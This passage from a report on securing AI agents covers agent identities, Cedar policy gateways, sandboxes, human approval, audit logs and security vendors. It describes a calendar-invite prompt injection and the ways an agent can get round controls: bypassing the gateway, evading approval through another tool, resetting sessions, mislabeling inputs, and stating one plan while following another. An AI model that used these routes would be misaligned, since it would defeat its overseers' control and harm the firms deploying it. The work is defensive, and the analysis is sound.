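Code review is changing the most. Requiring a colleague's approval worked reasonably well when people wrote code slowly enough for others to read it. GitHub now says human reviewers cannot read every line agents produce, and it offers AI reviewers to help. If a company lets those AI reviewers approve changes, it replaces a person's judgement with a model's at the step meant to catch a model's mistakes. The company then needs the reviewing model to be reliable, which depends in large part on its training.

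## How an agent's action is authorised and contained

A pull request gives a company time to review an agent's change, because nothing reaches production until somebody merges it. Many of an agent's other actions take effect immediately. If an agent asks a cloud provider to delete a disk, the disk is gone before anyone can object. The company therefore has to check such requests before they reach the system that would carry them out.

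Suppose Ruth, an engineer at an online shop, asks an agent to add a column for gift messages to the orders table in staging, the copy of the shop that her team uses for testing. The agent has to read the table's current layout, or schema. Then it has to write and run a migration, a short script in the database language SQL that changes the schema. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell the controls that would apply to the agent during this task.

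### A credential for the agent

The simplest way to give the agent access would be to let it use Ruth's token. Every system would then treat the agent as Ruth. It could do anything she can, the logs would show only her name, and the company could not revoke the agent's access without revoking hers.

The large cloud providers offer agents their own accounts. Microsoft lists its version, Entra Agent ID, as generally available. A company creates a blueprint for each kind of agent and an identity for each agent of that kind. The blueprint holds the credentials, which the agent uses to request an access token whenever it needs to act.

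Ruth's agent would use what Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. She signs in to the application where she types her request, and the application passes her token to the agent's service. The service exchanges it for a new token that lets the agent act for her. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the agent needs delegated permissions, and users have to consent before the agent can reach their data. Access tokens usually expire within an hour or two, so a thief who copies one has limited time to use it.

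An agent that runs overnight has nobody to act for, so it uses its own permissions. For older systems that accept only user accounts, Microsoft lets a company pair the agent with a second account, marked as belonging to an AI agent.

Compass Security (2026), a security firm that examined Entra Agent ID, points out that anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent made from it. A company that uses one blueprint for all its agents saves some setup work, but one set of stolen credentials could then give an attacker access to everything those agents can reach.

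Google's equivalent, Agent Identity, is a separate type of principal, the security term for whoever makes a request. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* distinguishes it from human users and from the generic service accounts that programs normally use. Agent Identity builds on SPIFFE, an open standard for giving software a cryptographic identity. The platform issues the identity automatically, so developers don't have to paste a password into a configuration file. Agent Identity is generally available for agents on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also supports on-behalf-of tokens in AgentCore, its set of services for running agents.

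### The gateway and the policy engine

Ruth's agent now has a token, but it shouldn't be able to use it to access the database directly. In AgentCore, the agent's tool calls go to a gateway, which checks each one with a policy engine before passing it on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check sits outside the agent because prompt injection or a mistake can defeat instructions and training. AWS therefore advises customers to treat the model as "an untrusted actor". Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than instructions and training, but hundreds of them are hard to audit.

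MCP's authorisation rules require a server to reject tokens issued for another service, so a token for the company calendar won't give access to the database. The protocol's July 2026 revision also requires each request to carry the tool's name in a header. This lets a gateway see what the agent is calling, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

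AWS made the policy engine generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write rules in Cedar, an open-source language, or in Dogwood, a newer extension of Cedar that can also refer to earlier events. A policy for Ruth's agent might look like this, with the gateway's full address shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
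  action in [AgentCore::Action::"StagingDb___read_schema",
             AgentCore::Action::"Change___request_approval"],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
);

permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"StagingDb___run_migration",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"Change___request_approval"::response{
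    eventResource: resource,
    input.sql: context.input.sql,
    output.approved: true }
}
when {
  principal.hasTag("client_id") &&
  principal.getTag("client_id") == "schema-agent"
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Storage___delete_volume",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.environment == "production" };
```

The first rule lets the agent read the staging schema and ask for approval. The second lets it run a migration only if a person approved exactly the same SQL within the past hour. The third forbids deleting a volume, or virtual disk, in production.

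| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the staging schema | Allow | The first rule permits it |
| Run the migration before approval | Deny | The session contains no matching approval |
| Run the migration after approval | Allow | The second rule's conditions now hold |
| Delete a production volume | Deny | No rule permits it, and the third forbids it |

The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a forbid rule overrides a permit rule regardless of their order. The third rule is therefore redundant today, but it would keep production protected if a colleague later wrote a broad rule letting the platform team delete volumes. Losing a production volume is the sort of harm at issue in the PocketOS deletion, described later.

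Each rule tests a principal, an action, a resource and a context. The principal is whoever the token identifies. With a delegated token that will often be Ruth, so the second rule also checks a token claim that identifies the agent. The action is the tool. AWS's *Schema constraints* requires the resource to be the gateway, not the database or disk that the agent is trying to access. The context is mainly the tool's inputs, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* adds the time of day, so a company could forbid migrations at night.

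The policy separates staging from production in a different way for each of its two kinds of tool. The migration tool can reach only the staging database, because whoever set it up gave it only staging's password. The deletion tool takes the environment as an input that the model fills in. If the model sends the identifier of a production disk but labels it "staging", the third rule does not apply, and only the absence of a permit prevents the deletion. AWS similarly distinguishes claims in a signed token, which the model can't alter, from inputs, which it can. A careful platform team would enforce important distinctions through credentials and the choice of tool.

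AgentCore also omits any tool that the policy would always deny from the list it shows the agent, so the gateway would never show Ruth's agent the deletion tool. This reduces "excessive agency", which is when a model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. The term is used by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws. The policy still has to deny calls to omitted tools, because an agent could find a tool's name in a document and try to call it.

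The Cedar policy language has deliberately few features so that software can prove things about a policy before anyone uses it. In an example from AWS, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and somebody adds a condition so that the refusal applies only above 200 units. An order for 73 units, which the old policy refused, now goes through, even though a rule with more conditions looks stricter. The analysis tool reports the new policy as more permissive. AWS also uses the tool to check rules that a language model has translated from plain English. It can detect a rule that never allows anything, but not a logically sound rule that gives the wrong people access.

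Google's Agent Gateway does a similar job. It was in private preview in spring 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) listed it as generally available by 30 July. Google Cloud released the access policies that the gateway uses on 31 August.

### The sandbox

Ruth's agent will probably test its migration before submitting it, which means running code. A ten-line Python script can bypass the gateway and connect directly to a database, so the policy engine would never receive the request.

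The sandbox closes this route. In AgentCore, an agent's session can run in its own microVM, a small virtual machine. Google's platform includes an Agent Sandbox for model-written code, and the Kubernetes community has an open-source project of the same name. The outbound network rules matter as much as the isolation. Ruth's company might let the sandbox reach only the gateway and an internal store of software packages. If the agent's script tries to connect directly to the database, the connection fails.

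The company can also restrict which callers the receiving system accepts. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, since June 2026 customers have been able to make an agent hosted on AgentCore's own runtime refuse any call that does not come from their gateway. For an ordinary database, the company has to write a firewall rule instead that admits only the migration tool.

Some customers want less isolation. In August 2026 AWS began to offer ordinary virtual servers for agents that need graphics processors or long sessions, which can last up to 14 days. Several agents can share one of these servers, and since November customers can run agents on them with elevated privileges. A company that uses these options gives up some of the separation between agents, so it has to rely more on permissions and network rules to contain them.

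### Approval by a person

Once the agent has written its SQL, it calls the approval tool, which shows the script to one of Ruth's colleagues and returns the answer. The agent can't approve its own script, because the "approved" value comes from the tool's output, which the engine records. The rule also compares the SQL in the approved request with the SQL in the migration request. If it checked only that some approval existed, the agent could get a harmless script approved and then run a different one.

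Companies can build the approval step in several ways. MCP lets a server pause during a call and show the user a form, and AgentCore's gateway has relayed these forms since May 2026. A company can also put the agent inside a larger workflow that waits for a person at fixed points.

An approval can go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval, so the original approval is no longer valid. Ruth's policy has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a colleague changes the orders table half an hour after the approval, the SQL still matches and the hour hasn't run out, but the script may now do something else.

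A shorter window would help. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* also shows how to make an approval valid for only one use. But its rules cannot require approval by two different people, because they count approval events and the same person could produce both.

A worse problem is that the agent may get the same result another way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls this approval evasion. Suppose Ruth's company also has a general database query tool that needs no approval, because people mostly use it for reports. The agent could change the table with that tool instead of the migration tool. Tallam's remedy is to require approval for the capability, here changing a schema, whatever tool the agent uses. For Ruth's company, that means giving the query tool a read-only database account.

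### The log

After the migration, somebody should be able to find out that Ruth asked for it, which agent ran it, who approved it and what SQL the database received. According to AWS's August 2026 announcement, reposted in HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, AgentCore records each policy decision with its context, so a reviewer can see why the engine blocked a call.

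An agent's actions can be hard to trace across separate logs. Microsoft logs agents' sign-ins and activity, but the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface to much of a company's Microsoft data, list an agent identity as an application and an agent's paired account as a user, without marking either as an agent. An investigator has to match these entries with the sign-in logs, as Microsoft advises, to tell which requests came from an agent.

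A log that keeps every input and output also creates a risk, because it contains copies of the data that the controls protect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests keeping the decisions where auditors can easily read them, and keeping the inputs and outputs separately, with tighter access and a shorter retention period.

### Why rules about single actions are not enough

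Most rules in Ruth's policy apply to one request at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the harms companies worry about often result from several requests that are each acceptable on their own. For example, an agent that prepares sales reports might read customer records and then email someone outside the company. A rule that applies only to the email can't detect that the agent may be leaking those records.

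Their proposal is to judge each action in the light of everything the agent has done before it. They call the sequence of steps so far a path and define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function takes the agent (A), the path so far (P), the action the agent proposes (s*), and information shared across all the company's agents (Σ), and returns the probability that the action would break the policy. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor who feeds in the same inputs gets the same answer.

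Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path. It returns 0 if the agent may use this type of tool and 1 if it may not. According to the paper, a system prompt telling the agent not to leak data isn't such a case. It makes bad paths less likely but doesn't prevent the agent from taking one.

To see how the function works for the sales report, suppose the company rates data sensitivity from 0 to 4 and gives customer records a 3. When an action sends data outside the company, one of the paper's policies returns the highest sensitivity the agent has accessed divided by the maximum rating. When the agent proposes to read the customer records, the policy returns 0 because no data leaves the company, and the engine logs a sensitivity of 3. When the agent then proposes to email a supplier, the policy returns 3/4, or 0.75. The same email would have scored 0 if the agent had read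 only a public price list, rated 0.

The engine combines all its policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If a second policy limits the length of a task and returns 0.1 at this point, the score for the email is 1 − 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.775. The company chooses the thresholds that determine whether the engine allows the action, pauses for a hint or a person's approval, or blocks the action and ends the task.

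Some policies need Σ because no single agent's path contains the problem. The paper's example is a bank that has to keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then passes a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a record that covers both shows that information may have reached the traders.

Across the whole company, the proposed engine is meant to maximise useful work while keeping the expected number of violations under a budget, B. This rules out blocking everything, which would produce no violations but also no work.

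The idea is sound, but the mathematics has problems. The combined score is the probability of at least one violation only if violations of the policies are independent, the same assumption that weakened GitHub's calculation about several AI reviewers. Two policies that react to the same email are hardly independent. The score also rises as a company adds policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a total of 0.64, which could block an action that scores low on every individual policy. The paper says early on that the score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but later lists this growth as an open problem.

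A single number also loses information the engine needs. In the paper's examples, sending data outside without approval and crossing the bank's information barrier both score 1. The engine should ask a person in the first case and stop in the second, but it can't distinguish them if it receives only the total.

The company-wide budget uses only the score of each task's last step, so it can omit an earlier leak. If the report agent emails the customer records and then saves a file on its own disk, the leak policy returns 0 because the last step sends nothing outside, and the leak is left out of the total. Using the highest score along the path would fix this.

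Kaptein and colleagues state that their paper presents no implementation or experimental results. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company that Kaptein and Khan list as an affiliation, but gives no measurements of it. They add that Kyvvu's scores currently express how serious a concern is, not a tested probability. The paper is best read as an argument about the information a policy engine needs.

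### Path rules in practice

Companies can already buy a simpler version. The approval rule in Ruth's policy is a path rule, because it depends on an earlier event. AWS released such rules in August 2026, and *Temporal policies* lists them as available in 16 regions. The sales report would need one more rule, which forbids the agent from emailing outside addresses after it has read customer records in the same session. This rule gives a yes or no without needing probabilities.

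A policy engine can hold at most 25 of these rules, and each can cover at most the past 24 hours. More seriously, each rule applies to only one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so it can start a new session with a clean history. AWS therefore warns that limits on the number of calls are not a security control against a determined caller. If the report agent chooses its own session identifier, it could read the records in one session and send the email in the next. The company should have the surrounding software set the identifier instead.

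*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a broader approach, in which the system labels each piece of data as public, internal, confidential or restricted when the agent reads it. The session also has a label, which can only become more restrictive, and the system checks it before every tool call. This avoids the need for a separate rule for each pair of tools, but an agent that has opened a confidential file stays under restrictions for the rest of the session, even when it sends an email unrelated to that file.

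Rules can also fail because of timing. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which a rule caps an agent's transfers at $5,000, and the agent sends three requests for $2,000 each at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The two rules differ by one word, which a reviewer could easily miss.

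The problem gets harder with several agents. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two agents that transfer money from different accounts belonging to the same team. The accounting system detects no conflict because the accounts are separate, but both transfers use up the team's allowance. The allowance check and the transfer have to happen as one step, or both agents can pass the check before either has spent anything. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's shared record can lag slightly and may miss violations when many agents run at once.

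Companies also lose some automated analysis when they add temporal rules, which depend on earlier actions, because the software that proves properties of Cedar policies cannot analyse them. This is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A sensible team would write as much as it can in plain Cedar and use temporal rules only for harms that depend on the order of actions.

### One decision point and four places to enforce it

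Tallam asks which part of a company's infrastructure should make the decision. At present several do. The firewall checks the address, the login system checks the token, the server checks the state of the machine, and a data-loss filter checks the text for account numbers. Each applies its own rules to only part of the relevant information. In the sales report example, all four could approve the email because none of them has a record of what the agent read earlier.

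The proposed architecture has five layers, or planes. The "reasoning plane", a policy service outside the model, makes every decision. It has access to the agent's plan, the session history, and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. The network, identity, endpoint and data planes then carry out its decisions with equipment most companies already own.

For Ruth's migration, the reasoning plane would decide once that the agent may change the orders table in staging. The network plane would open a route to the staging database, and the identity plane would issue a short-lived credential for this migration. The endpoint plane would confirm that the agent is running in an approved sandbox. The data plane would withhold customers' details, since the task concerns only the table's layout. Each plane's report would go into one record with the original decision.

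Under zero-trust security, as set out by the US standards body NIST, every access has to pass a policy check, even when the request comes from inside the company network. Tallam extends this older idea by applying the check to each step an agent takes.

Tallam's architecture is strongest at handling delegation. Suppose Ruth may read and change the staging database and read the production one. She gives a task to a planning agent that may read and change staging, and the planner passes it to a second agent that may change staging and delete volumes. The architecture gives the second agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds, so it can only change staging. It can't delete a volume for Ruth, because neither she nor the planner could. The on-behalf-of tokens described earlier fall short here because they keep only the last link in the chain.

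Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, send it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the inputs, wait for a condition to be met or undo what the agent did. If Ruth's agent requests access to the whole database, the system can give it access to only the orders table and let it continue.

Tallam considers an agent's planning stage the most powerful point at which to intervene, but admits that most current agents offer no explicit way to do so. Many don't write out a plan at all. In September 2026, AgentCore added checks before and after each tool call, which are useful but come after the plan is formed. An agent can also state one plan and follow another, so checks on its tool calls are needed even if its plan has been checked.

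Tallam's promises about how the architecture handles failure are hard to reconcile. Tallam writes that no action goes ahead unless every applicable plane has carried out its part. But to save time, the design lets companies treat some planes as "compensating", so an action can start before they finish and the system undoes it if they fail. That works for a database change with a backup, but not for an email that has already been sent.

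Putting every decision in one place also creates a risk, because an attacker who takes over the reasoning plane controls what all the others do. Tallam assumes in the list of threats that this doesn't happen. The four planes still have some protection, since an action stops if it conflicts with a plane's own constraints. Companies that adopt the design should keep those constraints strict.

Tallam agrees with Kaptein and colleagues on the main point, that a decision-maker with memory should sit outside the model. One paper focuses on what the decision-maker should compute and the other on where to enforce the result. *SARC* (2026) describes path policies as largely complementary to its own framework, which specifies the points where a system would evaluate them. Tallam built and tested the core of the policy engine, but not the full architecture with working agents.

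### What can still go wrong

The controls described so far work only if the agent's actions pass through them. AgentCore's policies apply to traffic that goes through its gateway. Its temporal policies don't control calls to hosted agents in another region or account, and if a request passes through a company's own software, that software has to forward a special token. Kaptein and colleagues mention an agent that bypasses the governed email tool by writing its own function to send email. When a company uses another firm's agent, it may get only a log afterwards, so it can detect a violation but not prevent it.

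The controls can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues want a policy engine that blocks all actions when it stops working, at least where a regulator requires guarantees. AgentCore's rate limits instead let a request through after a temporary error. That is reasonable for limits meant to share capacity fairly, but it makes them unreliable for stopping theft.

Rules cover only the cases somebody thought of. The path framework relies on the assumption that agents aren't looking for ways around the rules, which its paper calls fragile. An agent that knew its own scores could cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. The framework "catches incidental violations; it cannot anticipate strategy". Whether an agent looks for such a series depends on the dispositions it learned in training, so the runtime control needs help from model-level alignment.

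An authorised action can also be a mistake. The policy engine can check whether Ruth's agent may run this SQL in staging, but not whether the SQL is right. The script might add the column and also delete an old one that another team still uses. The engine treats the whole script as text inside one permitted call. Tallam deliberately leaves such errors out of scope because the architecture governs what an agent may do, not how well it does it. Tests, backups and a better model all help with these errors.

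That leaves the colleague who approves the script. A person who reads it properly might catch the deleted column, but people get tired. If 50 agents each ask for approval 20 times a day, and each request takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all takes more than eight hours a day. AWS warns of approval fatigue, and Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer under time pressure, facing "a wall of context", provides real oversight. They recommend asking for approval only when a policy has already flagged something worth a person's attention. In Ruth's company, that might mean letting the engine approve migrations that only add columns and sending the rest to a colleague, which would require a check that can reliably distinguish the two.

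## What cloud security vendors sell for agents

A gateway can only govern agents that are connected to it. Suppose Tom, a salesman at Ruth's company, builds an agent to handle his email and calendar, and the platform team never hears about it. Security vendors sell products that find agents like Tom's. They also sell products that assess what an agent can reach, filter what it reads and writes, block its actions, and manage its credentials.

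In *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026), Kunal Anand describes an attack that Tom's agent might face. Anand is chief product officer of F5, which sells equipment and software for managing network traffic. In his example, an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invite. Without Tom clicking on anything, the agent processes the invite, follows the instruction, and exposes files and passwords, all steps it has permission to take.

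### Finding agents and checking what they can reach

One way to find Tom's agent is to look for its traffic, and F5 bought SurePath AI to do this. According to Techzine's *F5 launches AI security platform and buys SurePath AI*, SurePath's product works "out of band", meaning that it analyses traffic without sitting in its path. It identifies approved and unapproved uses of AI, and traces tool calls and connections to MCP servers. It doesn't require changes to applications, which helps security teams that lack a full list of the applications they have.

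This analysis can't stop a request, though. It would list Tom's agent but wouldn't stop it from obeying the invite. It might miss the agent if the agent runs in an outside cloud service and reads Tom's calendar from there, because that traffic may never cross the company's network.

Zenity, a specialist in agent security, connects to the services people use to build agents, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ChatGPT Enterprise (Faisal, 2026, *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity*). If Tom built his agent on one of these, Zenity could find it wherever its traffic goes. If he wrote it himself in Python, Zenity couldn't find it through those connections, and the company would have to rely on network analysis or software installed on his laptop.

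Zenity also maps the data, tools and permissions that each agent can reach, which vendors call posture management. The map might show that Tom's agent, which reads invites from strangers, can also open a folder of passwords. Somebody would still have to remove that access, but doing so would protect the passwords even if the model followed every hidden instruction it read. For that reason, posture management may be the most valuable service in the catalogue.

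Other products test an agent before a company deploys it. The Chinese trade site CBINEWS, in *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026), describes two from startups that the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November. Dreadnode's product attacks the agent with more than 100 intrusion techniques, checks the MCP servers it depends on, and ranks the weaknesses by severity. Fiddler's product tries different combinations of models and settings to find the one with the lowest risk.

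Fiddler's product could increase demand for alignment, because a company that compares models this way has a reason to pay for the one that behaves best. A company that only buys firewalls may not care which model it runs.

### Filtering what an agent reads and writes

A filter checks text going into or out of the agent's model and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Fiddler's filter uses its own models, called Centor, so it is a model-based monitor. Vendors usually call such filters guardrails, which is confusing because CNCF uses the same word for fixed rules. The chief executive of CalypsoAI, another company F5 bought, describes guardrails "that adapt as models change" in Al Bawaba's *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI to bring advanced AI guardrails to large enterprises*. Buyers should ask which kind a vendor sells, since fixed rules and adaptive filters fail in different ways.

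In the calendar example, F5 wants its controls to block only the hidden instruction, so the agent can still read the invite and do its job. That would be better than switching the agent off, but the filter has to distinguish the attacker's instruction from ordinary requests, and "please send the draft contract to everyone on this invite" could be either.

Filters also have to be fast. Fiddler says Centor adds under 80 milliseconds per request, so an agent that makes 200 requests during a task would lose less than 16 seconds. Most people would tolerate that, but 80 milliseconds is little time to judge whether a request fits with everything the agent has done in the past hour. Data443, which sells a competing product, lists the trade-off between speed and depth of policy among the category's unsolved problems.

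### Blocking actions and managing credentials

CrowdStrike mainly sells software that protects laptops and servers. CrowdStrike (2026) describes its product for agents, Falcon Guardian, as combining that software with hooks in the agent and inspection of the device's network traffic. A hook is a point where the agent's program hands control to other software before continuing, so a security product can block a tool call before it runs. This works only if the agent supports hooks and runs on a device the product covers.

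Falcon Guardian also has an "AI Kill Switch", which an administrator triggers by hand to shut an agent down, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. If an agent makes a tool call every two seconds and the administrator takes five minutes to react, the agent will have made 150 calls by then. The switch would still help with an agent that might otherwise run all night. According to CBINEWS, CrowdStrike's Michael Devins calls it a first step towards coordinated containment across devices, identities, cloud services, business applications and browsers.

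A network product can limit where an agent connects. In Otto (2026), *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, CrowdStrike's chief business officer explains that its own software focuses on what an agent does on a device, while Zscaler's sets rules for what the agent can access over the network. A Zscaler rule could stop Tom's agent from contacting the attacker's server. The rule would help less if the hidden instruction told the agent to email the passwords through Tom's usual service. Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, sells a gateway for agents. Like Amazon's, it can refuse only the requests that pass through it.

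Anand acknowledges that F5 and Zenity each have limits. F5's equipment sits in the path of the traffic and can block a request, but it has no information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. Zenity has that information, but it "can enforce to the extent of its integrations", meaning only where the agent's platform allows it. F5 plans to combine the two by training Zenity's models of agent behavior on F5 traffic data, then using those models in its own controls to identify what is normal for each agent.

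Together, the two products should catch some attacks that neither would catch alone. But F5's equipment, which could enforce a fixed rule, would sometimes act on a model's prediction, which may be wrong. An agent that has behaved badly since its first day might also look normal.

Products for managing machine identities track the keys, tokens and service accounts that programs use. SailPoint, an identity company, moved further into this area in June 2026 when it bought the startup Entro, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*. A company with agents on several clouds needs to track the credentials that each provider issues. In the calendar example, an identity product would help mainly after the attack, when the company has to revoke the agent's token and replace every password it exposed.

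### Which products can refuse an action

Tom's invite gives a rough way to sort the products.

| Product | Where it works | What it could do about the invite |
|---|---|---|
| SurePath AI | Beside the network path | Report that the agent exists |
| Zenity | Agent-building services and devices | Report excessive access, and refuse actions where the service allows it |
| Dreadnode | Test attacks | Report the weakness in advance |
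| Fiddler's Centor | The agent's prompts and outputs | Refuse text that a model judges harmful |
| Falcon Guardian | The device running the agent | Refuse an unauthorised action |
| AI Kill Switch | The device running the agent | Stop the agent once an administrator decides to |
| Zscaler | The network path | Refuse a forbidden connection |

Fiddler also sells a product that only reports. CrowdStrike (2026) promises to let companies see what every agent did, understand why, and "prove it stayed within its task". A good log can show what an agent did. Understanding why is harder, since an agent's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its actions, and proving that it stayed within its task depends on somebody having defined the task precisely.

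Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), by Dion Hinchcliffe, compares 23 products and also distinguishes reach from the power to enforce. One product may list AI systems across a whole company but control only some of them. Another may block a tool call reliably but have no information about the business rule behind it. The report warns that even a perfectly logged agent can "spend the budget before anybody reads the log".

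The distinction is right, and buyers should apply it to every product they consider. Frontier's assessments of the products deserve less weight because they rest on public documents available on 9 November 2026 and are not meant to rank or certify anything. Frontier separates documented controls from claims, launches and previews, which makes it more careful than most comparisons of this kind. The introduction explains this method but does not mention who paid for the research, which would matter if a vendor did.

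### How the market formed

Most of these products began at small firms that larger security companies then bought. One early buyer was Palo Alto Networks (2025), which announced its purchase of Protect AI on 28 April 2025 and completed it in July. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* lists the combined company's offerings as model scanning, posture management, test attacks, runtime protection and security for agents. The company still wanted a gateway, and Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced on 29 May 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes one.

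In September 2025, CrowdStrike announced a deal to buy Pangea, which filters prompts, and said this would "pioneer the category of AI detection and response" (CrowdStrike, 2025). In November 2026 it added Fiddler and Dreadnode, and then Zscaler. F5 bought CalypsoAI for filtering and SurePath for discovery, then agreed on 3 December 2026 to buy Zenity. Fortinet bought Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026). Cisco acted before any of them, buying Robust Intelligence in 2024. Data443 describes Robust Intelligence's product as broader than runtime control because it also covers fairness and changes in a model's performance over time.

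The prices F5 agreed to pay, $180 million for CalypsoAI and about $700 million for Zenity, are official. Others come from the press. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike snaps up Pangea to boost AI security* values the Pangea deal at around $260 million. According to CBINEWS, the Wall Street Journal put Fiddler and Dreadnode together at $495 million, with about four-fifths of that for Fiddler. Unofficial figures can be quite wrong. On 30 November, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that F5 was in talks to buy Zenity for about $1 billion, and three days later F5 announced a price 30% lower.

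The two largest deals are limited evidence about agents because both buyers had other reasons for them. Google (2025) agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company, and the deal closed on 11 March 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz*, 2026). Google justified the price by citing the growth of cloud security and customers' use of several clouds at once. CrowdStrike mentioned agents when it announced its $43.9 billion deal for Zscaler, but it was also buying an established network business with about 8,000 customers that CrowdStrike did not yet have.

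Comparing these sums with what laboratories spend on alignment would also be a mistake, because the money from an acquisition goes to the acquired company's shareholders. An acquisition shows that the buyer expects companies to spend a lot on controlling agents, but it doesn't itself create new controls or take researchers away from training safer models.

The AI laboratories are entering the market too. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counts 37 cybersecurity deals in October 2026 and includes two of them, Anthropic and Cohere, among the companies with significant deals. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI now sell both agents and the means of governing them, and worries that the governance is therefore not independent. The concern is fair because a laboratory that supervises its own agents has much the same conflict of interest as a developer who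 approves their own code. But no outside vendor has as much access to the model, so a company might sensibly buy the laboratory's controls and have somebody else check them.

### What vendors' documents can prove

A vendor's documentation is good evidence that a feature exists and of what it is supposed to cover. It is also often the best source on a product's limits. For example, CrowdStrike's kill switch needs a person to press it, which isn't clear from the name. Vendors' admissions about limits still need to be read with care. Anand's remark about the limits of F5 and Zenity appeared in a post announcing the purchase that was meant to fix those limits.

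Documentation is much weaker evidence that a control works. F5 cites independent testing that found "up to 98.2% security efficacy" for its guardrails, according to IT Brief New Zealand. *CrowdStrike to acquire AI security firm Pangea, expanding platform* reports that CrowdStrike claimed up to 99% for Pangea's defence against prompt injection, with a delay of under 30 milliseconds. Both percentages are maximums, so typical results could be much lower.

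Even if the filter really does stop 98.2% of malicious invites, that may not be enough. If an attacker sends Tom's agent 100 different invites and the filter has an independent 98.2% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.982^100, or about 84%. Real attempts are not independent. The chance could be lower because a filter that stops one invite will probably stop others with similar wording, or higher because an attacker who sees what fails can change the wording.

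The figures also leave out false alarms. Even a filter that wrongly stops only one harmless request in a thousand would cause a thousand interruptions a day at a company whose agents make a million daily requests. Staff would soon ask for a looser setting, and the filter would then stop fewer attacks than it did in the test.

F5 also advertises a testing product with more than 140,000 attack patterns. A large collection helps a company find known weaknesses, but passing the tests is less informative than failing them, because an attacker can write an instruction that isn't in the collection.

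None of these numbers covers an agent that is trying to get around the controls. Prompt injection tests measure whether an outsider can misuse a well-behaved agent. To learn whether Falcon Guardian could contain a capable, uncooperative agent, testers would have to let one look for gaps between the hooks, the network rules and the credentials. Frontier's comparison can't show this either, because it relied on reading documents rather than attacking the products.

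Vendors also benefit when customers are worried about agents. *Zenity Raises $125 Million*, published by Intel Capital, one of Zenity's investors, reports that the company tripled its revenue in each of the past two years. Zenity's researchers also help lead OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents, so the company helps define the dangers its products address. This is common in security, where the people who understand an attack best often work for companies that sell defences, but it is a reason to want other contributors to the list. Entrepreneur India's *F5 Acquires SurePath AI, Launches AI Security Platform for CISOs* quotes Anand dismissing most AI security as "a wrapper around a chatbot" in a statement from the launch of F5's own platform.

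Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that companies should use deterministic controls wherever they can, and should make identity a primary control because stolen credentials are as useful to a machine as to a person. This advice suits Sophos, which sells conventional security and promotes one of its reports at the end of the article, but it may still be right. McKerchar also credits safeguards that Sophos does not control. He thinks a model's behaviour has real security value as an extra layer of defence, and that alignment is no longer "someone else's research problem".

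A company choosing among these products can test them itself during a trial. It could send its own agents invites with harmless hidden instructions, such as one to email a dummy file to a test address, and vary the wording whenever a product catches one. It should also run a normal week's work through each product and count the interruptions. The company would learn more about its own risk from these tests than from a vendor's percentage, though they wouldn't show how a product handles a determined agent.

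## Controlled tests of runtime controls and model-level defences

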